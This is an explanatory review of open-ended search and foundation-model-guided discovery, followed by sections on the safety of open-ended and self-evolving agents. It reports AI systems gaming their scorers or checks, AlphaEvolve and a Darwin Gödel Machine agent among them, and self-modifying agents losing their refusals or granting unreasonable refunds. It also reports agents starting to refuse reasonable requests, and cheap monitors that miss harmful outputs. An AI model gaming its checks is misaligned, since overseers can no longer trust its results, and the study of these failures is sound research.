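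Counting possibilities can make a problem look much harder than it is, because real problems have structure. The Game of Life is one of 10<sup>154</sup> cellular automaton rules, but its outcomes depend only on whether a cell is alive and how many of its neighbours are alive. These conditions give 18 cases, so there are only 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 rules of this kind, which a computer could list in about a quarter of a second at a million a second. Deep Sea has an exponential number of paths but few squares, and an enormous number of neural networks can make a robot stop in the same place.

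The size of a search space alone does not show that every search in it will fail. Tseng and colleagues point to a method that came close to an unexploitable strategy in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose tree of possible games is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than that of Go. Liu and colleagues stress that the exponential bounds describe the worst case, so large classes of problems may be easier.

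But structure helps a method only if the method can use it. Limiting the search to the 262,144 rules requires already knowing that counting neighbours is enough, and it excludes every rule in which direction matters. The Go programs had thousands of examples of a simple pattern and still did not form the general idea that an amateur learns from an explanation.

Structure also helps more with finding a solution than with ruling out failures. A search for a good Go strategy can ignore almost all of the 10<sup>172</sup> positions if what it learns from the rest is usually right, but a guarantee that no opponent can win must also hold in the positions the search ignored. KataGo had learned enough about the structure of Go to beat every human who played normally, but not enough to protect it from an opponent that searched for exceptions.

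## Using learned knowledge to narrow the search

A search can succeed in an enormous space if it is guided towards the small part that matters. Today that guidance comes mainly from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on text, images or code that people have produced. Researchers can use them to choose what to try next or which results to keep.

Good proposals can greatly shorten a search. The lock with a 40-digit binary code takes about 550 billion blind guesses on average. Suppose the digits are instead 40 steps of a proof, each with two options, and a model picks the right option 90% of the time. It gets all 40 right in about 1.5% of attempts, or once in 68 tries. For a 400-step proof it would need about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> tries, but a model that is right 99% of the time would need only 56. The gain depends on patterns the model has learned, and a random code has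 none, so there the model does no better than chance.

### Choosing tasks with a language model

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can still get lost in trivial variations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is learnable, and there is always another one. Their method asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting:

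1. Test the agent at intervals, and keep two running averages of its success on each task, one that reacts quickly to change and one that reacts slowly.
2. Give each task a weight based on the gap between the two averages. A gap in either direction counts, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing.
3. Show the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others are interesting.
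4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then pick tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.2, and collecting seven pieces of wood and collecting eight each have a weight of 0.3. With learning progress alone, the pickaxe task has a 25% chance of being picked. If the model classifies both wood tasks as boring, that chance rises to 99.7%.

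Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which the language model invented the tasks and wrote code to check them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

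| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

Removing the language model greatly reduced performance in every environment. In Crafter, the full method learned even more of the repetitive tasks than the version without the language model, despite having mostly skipped them, probably because collecting seven pieces of wood takes the same skill as collecting one. The full method also did about as well as a version that used the researchers' judgement of what was interesting.

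The Crafter test was easy for the judge because the boring tasks were repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones, which a language model can recognise from their names. In the AI2-THOR comparison, the researchers tested agents only on tasks that had come up in training. The random tasks could require up to ten conditions in a row, while the language model could propose something as simple as finding the coffee machine, so part of its lead may come from easier tasks.

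### Writing new tasks as code

The OMNI agents could choose only tasks that their environment allowed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let a language model write the environment as well, in Python code for an existing physics simulator. The method starts with three task descriptions in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task from the archive, and show a language model the most similar past tasks, both solved and failed.
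2. Ask for a new task that is interesting and not too hard, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
3. Have a language model write the code for the scene, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, return the error messages to the model, up to five times.
4. Ask a language model whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if not.
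5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier one.
6. Add the task to the archive if the agent succeeds. Otherwise, revise the task and try again, and after several failures store it as failed.

The archive works like POET's collection of obstacle courses, except that its tasks don't have to be described by a list of numbers or built by a terrain generator. In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the model then proposed a bridge with both. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

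Faldor and colleagues compared the full method with a version without an archive and a version that didn't request interesting tasks or check whether tasks were interesting. The full method covered significantly more of a two-dimensional map of task descriptions. It also did better on a stricter version of ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

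The second result is partly circular. The stricter count includes only tasks that a foundation model classifies as interesting, so the version without an interestingness model was scored on what the researchers had removed from it. The map is better evidence, although it came from runs that assumed the robot would solve every task. The test of success was also unreliable. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with its results 72.7% of the time, so the archive probably contains some tasks that no agent really solved.

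Training data can also bias a proposer towards common tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent based on a small language model choose its own tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in the data used to train language models. When the agent failed to record a finished task, it often proposed the same one again. Saving each task with its outcome made later tasks more varied, which supports the use of an archive in OMNI-EPIC. The study used one model with four billion parameters and reported no measurements, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

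### Scoring artificial life with an image model

Researchers searching for patterns in Lenia previously had to design a way to tell patterns apart or train one on Lenia's own images. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures that people would consider similar tend to get similar lists.

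Their method, ASAL, can look for a simulation that keeps producing new sights. It chooses the simulation settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\,\langle v_T, v_{T'}\rangle\Big],$$

where $v_T$ is CLIP's list for the picture at time *T*, and the angle brackets measure the similarity of two lists. In words, ASAL compares each picture with every earlier picture from the same simulation, keeps the highest similarity, and averages these values over time. A low average means that the simulation rarely returns to anything it has shown before.

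Suppose a simulation produces four pictures. The second has a similarity of 0.6 to the first. The third has similarities of 0.5 and 0.7 to the earlier ones, and the fourth has 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The highest similarities for these three pictures are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the score is their average, 0.7. A simulation that freezes or repeats itself scores close to 1. This is novelty search with one nearest neighbour, where the archive is the simulation's own past and the behaviour descriptor is CLIP's numbers.

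Kumar and colleagues used CLIP to score all 262,144 cellular automata that work by counting live neighbours. Conway's Game of Life scored in the top 5%. That is encouraging, since people have found Life interesting for decades, but the top 5% still contains about 13,000 rules. The space was also small enough to check completely, so they used CLIP only to score rules, not to choose which ones to test.

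In larger spaces, ASAL searches for a set of simulations that all look different. The researchers repeated this search for Lenia and for Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, with other ways of comparing pictures. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and both were clearly better than comparing raw pixels, since two screens of static can look the same to a person but differ in almost every pixel. But the researchers judged how varied the results were by eye and did not measure it.

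### Program search with an automatic scorer

OMNI and ASAL rely on learned models to judge what is interesting. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses them mainly to make proposals and leaves the judging to an ordinary program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a simple starting program and a scorer, which is code that runs any candidate and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

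1. Take a program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Have a language model write changes to the program.
4. Run the changed program through the scorer.
5. Store the program and its score in the database, which borrows from MAP-Elites and keeps varied programs as well as the best ones.

The first version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that this approach needs no training on the problem. The models' parameters and the scorer stay fixed during the search, and only the database changes.

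AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses complex numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For ordinary arithmetic, nobody had found a method that took fewer than 49 and also worked block by block on larger matrices. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms the system had optimised were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

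Searching through programs helps because many good solutions have short descriptions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that a few lines of code can often produce an elegant graph, while countless mediocre graphs have no simple program. They usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution instead of constructing one directly. One call to a language model can then start millions of trials that each take little compute. The model's knowledge narrows the choice of search strategy, and the program tests candidates by brute force.

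People still contributed a great deal. For one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction. After the researchers gave it the size that was possible, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on distances worked better than the number of touching pairs. That number doesn't change when two cylinders get closer without touching, so it can't guide the search toward contact.

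### How much the language model contributes

AlphaEvolve generally performs better with stronger models. On a fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On the problem about sets of points, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the best models could do worse than runs that mixed in some cheaper ones, possibly because weaker models add variety.

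*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a similar system that can also look up outside research. On packing circles, its score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without the lookups and to 2.981 with them, so the model's own knowledge provided about nine-tenths of the gain. On predicting properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to only 0.797 without the lookups and to 0.815 with them. The value of a model's existing knowledge evidently depends on the problem.

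A high final score doesn't show that a system has invented anything. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four openly available agents, with 100 rounds of changes per run. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program, but structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

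The researchers also took programs from midway through runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. So on these problems, the language model made its useful structural changes early, and standard optimisation could have replaced much of what came later. The study did not include AlphaEvolve itself, and 100 rounds is a short search, so longer runs with stronger models might give different results.

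### Exploiting the scorer or the judge

Program search with a fixed scorer regularly leads to reward hacking. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scorer instead of solving the problem. One kind of gap arises when a condition should hold everywhere but the scorer tests only some points. For example, a function may have to stay positive, and the scorer may check it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) passes this test because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

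Programs can also become too specialised without cheating. Pelleriti and colleagues used the contest's private tests to rescore programs for competitive coding problems. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score improved.

A learned judge adds weaknesses of its own. Zhang and colleagues expected that training a task generator to score highly on their interestingness model would eventually make the model a poor guide, and suggested updating it with human feedback. OMNI did not test this, since its language model only answered prompts and received no reward for its choices. But Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the flaws that AlphaEvolve exploited, and SCOPE's Solver exploited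 its Judge's preference for long answers when there was no penalty for length. Learned judges therefore seem least reliable when a search or training process optimises directly against them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof has a much better scorer. Lean is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language, step by step, and accepts it only if every step follows. Its criterion is always the same:

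$$\text{Verifier}(\pi, T) = 1,$$

where $\pi$ is the proof and *T* the theorem. Used alone as a reward, this would be as unhelpful as the combination lock, because every wrong proof scores zero. A search has to get its direction from elsewhere, such as a model's learned sense of which steps are promising.

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The next day OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has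 an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, applied block by block, give an exponent of about 2.79.

According to Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-sided shapes, and Lean verified this proof too.

These results are the strongest evidence that a fixed objective need not be the bottleneck. The standard for a valid proof did not change, and the space of possible proofs is infinite. The results also go beyond what Georgiev and colleagues expected of AlphaEvolve in 2025. They found it good at results already within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder's LessWrong analysis, found that counterexamples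 made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the successes do not consist mainly of finding one clever example.

But a finished proof shows only that the theorem is true, not how the system found it. A system whose final answers face a fixed test can still be trained in many ways, including on changing tasks or against opponents. The proofs therefore show that major discoveries can occur under a criterion that never changes, but not that a single fixed loss produced the models that made them.

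### Games with unstated goals

Unlike a proof checker, ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration. It puts a player in unfamiliar interactive environments without stating the goal, so the player has to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. These results count against the idea that models trained on human data can succeed only when they are given a goal. Astra's gain of almost 30 points on the adapted setup also shows how much scores depend on the software around a model.

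The environments have goals, though the player has to discover them, and people designed every environment to be solvable by people. A model that has learned how games usually work can therefore start with good guesses. The scores don't separate the contribution of these guesses from that of exploration, and they don't show how the same models would do in a world that nobody designed to be understood.

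### What the evaluator ignores

The successes in mathematics and programming depended on automatic scoring. Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, write that its automatic scorer is a limitation as well as an advantage, because it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues more generally that systems of this type can do science only in "domains with evaluators". For example, a program can check a proof in seconds, but it cannot immediately determine whether a drug will be safe after ten years of use.

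In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) describe an ordinary AI task as one where people have already supplied the problem, variables, goal, tools and evaluator. They argue that a system can search this structure very well and still answer the wrong question, because a "search objective cannot recover a property that its evaluator systematically ignores." For example, if a scorer for drug molecules measures only how strongly they bind to a target, testing a million more molecules won't reveal which ones are toxic.

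Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Novelty search scored robots without regard to the exit and still nearly always solved the hard maze. Program search can likewise produce simple, readable solutions when the scorer measures only performance, because language models have learned to write such code. But the maze program still had to detect when a robot reached the exit. A search can happen to find a property that its evaluator doesn't measure, but nothing makes it keep that property, and it can't report having found it. The claim is right in this weaker form, and that limitation is enough to cause problems in practice.

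Lean accepts a proof of a trivial statement as readily as a proof of VP ≠ VNP, so something else has to decide which theorems are worth proving. In the famous cases, mathematicians had made that decision decades earlier. Learned models of interestingness could make some of these decisions, but they get their standards from people. Hughes and colleagues count that as an advantage, because it directs the search towards discoveries that matter to people and narrows the space considerably. However, the search may also miss anything people have not yet learned to find interesting.

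It is unclear how serious this is. Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their system's environments resemble some in its training data, although they searched online and found no matches. They hope that a growing archive of discoveries will extend the model's judgement beyond human examples, but they have not tested this. The new proofs show that learning from people doesn't limit a system to answers that people already have, but it is much less clear whether such a system can also choose questions that people haven't already asked.

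Yang and colleagues propose letting a system revise the problem, the variables and the evaluator when evidence shows them to be inadequate. Their main example is GALILEO, a drug-discovery project that combines AI reasoning with robots and hands-on laboratory work. Over five rounds of designing small proteins, laboratory measurements changed which targets the project pursued, which tests it ran and how it designed the next molecules. GALILEO shows that such revisions are possible in a real project, but it is a single case in one field, and the researchers distinguish it from their broader claim about general-purpose systems.

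## What is lost when the objective is no longer fixed

A system that revises its own evaluator can correct the evaluator's blind spots, but its developers lose a fixed standard. When the objective is fixed, developers can read it before training, test finished systems against it, and hold later versions to it.

In the small maze, a designer can predict from the reward at the exit that a well-trained agent will take the shortest route. Novelty search has an equally short formula, but its scores depend on the archive, so a designer has to run the first 99 generations to find out what it will reward in the hundredth.

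A fixed reward also makes faults easier to trace. OpenAI linked its models' frequent mentions of goblins to one reward by using that reward to score outputs with and without creature words. If the reward had kept changing during training, staff would have needed a saved copy of every version to run the same comparison.

A fixed objective can still be misspecified, and an agent can learn aims that differ from the reward it trained on. But people have a better chance of finding and correcting an error in an objective that doesn't change.

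### The tension between control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can constrain an open-ended search to make its products safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They compare two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which greatly slows progress.

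They distinguish three levels at which a search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designers want, including safety. The explicit incentives are what the search selects for. Agent incentives are the aims the resulting agents develop for themselves.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. If the aim of evolution had been to produce beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, would not have included that aim. Human desires also diverged from the incentive. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

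Ecoffet and colleagues think this second departure did a lot of good, because people who cared only about reproducing would have no use for justice or art. Safety researchers usually try to prevent such departures. The human example is weak evidence that similar departures would turn out well in machines, because it is a single case and people judge it by the values it produced.

The paper makes few firm recommendations, but proposes ways to study the main open questions:

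| Open question | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| How repeatable are the results? | Run a search for a while, continue it in several copies with different random numbers, and compare them |
| Can designers steer a search through its incentives? | Train a controller to turn a precisely stated aim into incentives that achieve it |
| Can a search avoid dangerous results without trying them? | Find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall |
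| Can people understand designs that a search invents? | Apply existing interpretability tools to agents from current searches |
| Do agents behave the same outside the simulator? | Train POET's walkers in one physics simulator and test them in a more realistic one |
| Can a few people guide a large search? | Train a model of their preferences and let it guide the search |

Avoiding dangerous results without trying them looks especially hard. A robot has to predict a crash to avoid it, and novelty search favours the behaviours the robot has least experience with.

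Evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of evolution afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

### Why open-ended systems are harder to predict

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) derives unpredictability from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. If an observer gives the system's next discovery a probability of 1/8, the usual loss, $-\log_2 p$, is 3 bits. The definition requires some later discovery to have a larger loss, such as 6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/64. So if the observer stops learning, there will always be a later discovery that is harder for them to predict. If the system works in biology, one of those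 discoveries could be a recipe for a dangerous virus.

This shows that people cannot foresee exactly what the system will produce, but they may still be able to guarantee some property of the output. For example, nobody can predict the text of the next AI-written proof, but Lean will accept it only if it is valid. The argument is therefore strongest where no reliable test for harm exists.

Sheth and colleagues name several other risks. They list their safeguards separately, and some apply to more than one risk:

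| Risk | Proposed safeguard | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the results | A second open-ended system that searches for harmful results the first might reach | It may miss some |
| Guidance goes out of date as the system and its environment change | Firm rules, and limits on how new each result may be | Rules can't cover every danger |
| Aims drift, or harmless parts interact badly | Repeated alignment training and tests of the whole system | The system may change again after a test |
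| People can't reproduce a result or trace its cause | Reasoning in plain language and interpretability tools | Many small causes may combine over a long run |
| Checking costs too much | Cheap monitors that pass doubtful cases to people or larger models | People never see what the monitors miss |
| Speed, novelty and safety conflict | Different priorities for different uses, such as slower work on drugs | Someone has to judge which uses are low-risk |
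| Society can't keep up, or nobody is clearly responsible | Limits on complexity, outside audits and public consultation | An audit describes the system at one moment |

Limits on novelty can let small changes add up to a large one. Suppose each new behaviour must lie within 0.1 units of one that people have already approved. A hundred approved steps in the same direction can end 10 units from the start. If developers instead measure distance from the original behaviours, they prevent this drift but confine the system to a small region.

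Monitors that take little compute reduce the work of checking results, but they don't remove the risk. If a system produces 10,000 results a day and ten are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful results still misses one a day.

A learning system may also find ways around its rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) builds on earlier collections of surprises from evolutionary computing by adding examples from modern learning systems. It argues that developers can't guarantee the safety of a system that can creatively get around its guardrails.

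The claim that speed, novelty and safety can't all be high at once is supported by examples, not measurements. Better checks could reduce the conflict between them, as automatic proof checking does in mathematics. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge opposing views, including that current systems are too weak to do great harm, that safeguards would stifle progress, and that such systems are uncontrollable anyway.

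### The case for open-ended discovery

Hughes and colleagues share many of these concerns but argue that superhuman AI needs open-ended discovery. An observer who has learned everything in a fixed dataset will find nothing new in a model trained on it. They accept that a rich enough dataset might teach a system how to keep discovering things, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because records seldom show how ideas and inventions developed. They expect progress to come from systems that form and test hypotheses, as scientists do.

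They treat safety as part of the minimum specification of a system worth building. One reason is that, under their definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people if its results become too complicated for them to learn from. Developers who want this kind of open-endedness therefore also need the system to explain its discoveries.

A system can keep running after it no longer meets the definition of open-endedness. Learning to predict its output doesn't make it harmless either, since an observer could get steadily better at predicting a series of increasingly dangerous viruses. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They also want its safety to improve as new problems arise, which can work only if people notice and survive the early failures.

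Their main claim doesn't require giving up fixed objectives. They count AlphaGo as open-ended to human observers so far, although the rules of Go never changed while it trained. This partly resolves the conflict with Sheth and colleagues, because a system can keep surprising people while a fixed test checks everything it produces. The conflict remains in fields where nobody can write such a test.

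### A fixed purpose with changing goals

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose letting a robot choose its own goals while people decide what those goals are for. They call what people want, such as sorted fruit, a purpose, and the robot's internal version of it a desire. Designers build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot learns others from its user. In each new place, the robot works out which concrete states would satisfy its desires, such as apples in one basket and pears in another.

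They illustrate the framework with an imaginary household robot. It values seeing a person smile at 1, and it values recharging more when its battery is low. At 30% charge, for example, reaching the charger is worth 0.7. Its user then adds purposes one at a time:

1. "Visit people during the day" is worth 1. A daytime visit that earns a smile now brings 2 in total, while a visit to someone asleep at night brings nothing.
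2. "Recharge at night" is worth up to 1. The user hopes this will leave the robot free during the day.
3. "Do not visit people at night" carries a penalty of 10. If the robot recharges and also visits someone that night, it scores 1 − 10 = −9 on its user's purposes.

The robot still chooses its routes and can form new goals in another home. But the user had to notice each gap in the instructions. For example, recharging during the day still carries no penalty. If the robot only added up its scores, it would also accept a night visit that earned 11 points elsewhere. The framework therefore allows a strict ranking, in which the robot must satisfy safety desires before considering any others.

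To check a goal against its purpose, one asks whether both pick out the same states of the world. Suppose the robot has learned to recognise daytime by how bright the room is:

| Situation | User wants a visit | Robot's goal is to visit |
|---|---|---|
| Bright room at noon | Yes | Yes |
| Dark room at noon | Yes | No |
| Lamp-lit room at midnight | No | Yes |
| Dark room at midnight | No | No |

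The robot's goal is wrong in two of the four situations, and in one of them the robot might wake someone. A real home has too many states to list. Baldassarre and colleagues leave the measure of overlap for later work.

How to measure success depends on whether the user needs one good result or many. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts to visit someone in the kitchen, 50% in the living room and 10% in the bedroom. If a visit to any room will do, the relevant success rate is 90%, but if the user wants the robot to be able to visit every room, the average of 50% is more informative.

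The framework describes what alignment between a person and a robot would mean, but the paper includes no experiment showing that a robot can learn a purpose correctly.

### Designing how aims change

In the purpose framework, people still choose the purpose. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* considers agents whose basic aims change during their lifetime, and argues there is a substantial probability that artificial general intelligence would be like this. Developers would then have to design the "meta-function" that changes the aims so that the aims settle at an equilibrium where the agent behaves in line with human values.

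A toy rule shows why this could work. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to people's privacy and *a* the weight people ask for, and suppose the agent moves halfway towards their request each time:

$$w \leftarrow w + \tfrac12(a-w).$$

If people always ask for a weight of 0.8, an agent that starts at 0.2 and moves halfway there each time goes to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, and approaches 0.8. It would do so from any starting weight, so the designers wouldn't need to get its initial aims right.

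But Sheth and colleagues warn that open-ended AI might gradually change people's values. Suppose people get used to the agent and ask for only 90% of its current weight each round. The same rule then multiplies *w* by 0.95 per round, so a weight of 0.8 falls to about 0.06 after 50 rounds. This process also approaches an equilibrium, at zero, where the agent ignores privacy.

Under the proposal, people can therefore still inspect a fixed rule, but the rule's effects depend on everything that feeds into it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems that extend their own standards of evaluation, warning that the mechanism that would make them open-ended would also make them hard to constrain. It calls for human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

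### Measurements of unwanted behaviour

Most recent experiments test language-model agents that retrain themselves or change their own memory, tools or procedures. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, and *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measured how often such systems refused harmful requests:

| What changed | Amount of change | Refusals before | Refusals after |
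|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a large coding model | 3 rounds | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Procedure for combining answers | 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Models from three families, using two self-evolution methods | 500 steps | 96–99% | 70–75% |

The first two rows come from Shao and colleagues. Telling the coding model to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The new procedure for combining answers, which generated three and chose among them, looked harmless but could favour a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous.

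Shao and colleagues also found that every model they tested became less safe when trained with Absolute Zero, even though the programming problems the models wrote for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, not enough to restore its original safety.

The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service test, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

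*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that if safety falls by 1% per generation, about 61% (0.99<sup>50</sup>) remains after 50 generations. This assumes a constant rate of loss. In the *Circuit Anchors* experiments, refusals fell quickly during the first 200 steps and then levelled off, while the customer-service agent failed suddenly.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and found that safety declined even when they learned from harmless tasks. Including examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began refusing reasonable requests.

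*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, pairing each self-modifying agent with a twin that could not modify itself. It let the agents modify themselves during a series of everyday tasks, then froze them and gave them safety tests. The self-modifying agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but they also had safety failures on tasks that their twins handled safely. Because the study searched for tasks on which only the self-modifying agent would fail, its results show that self-modification can cause such failures, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

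*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The paper also reports that one agent gamed a check instead of solving the problem, and that this happened more often when agents could see the checks.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of a changing objective. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the language model, the benchmarks and the method for choosing which agents to modify all stayed fixed. The search for a better way to combine answers also had a fixed objective, which measured performance on coding problems but not safety. Das and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. So although the results are good evidence that systems can become less safe as they change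 themselves, they only weakly support the claim that self-set goals are the cause.

Comparable measurements for agents trained on curiosity bonuses are hard to find. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on tasks chosen by people, some on tasks chosen for novelty and some on tasks they set themselves, and then give every copy the same safety tests.
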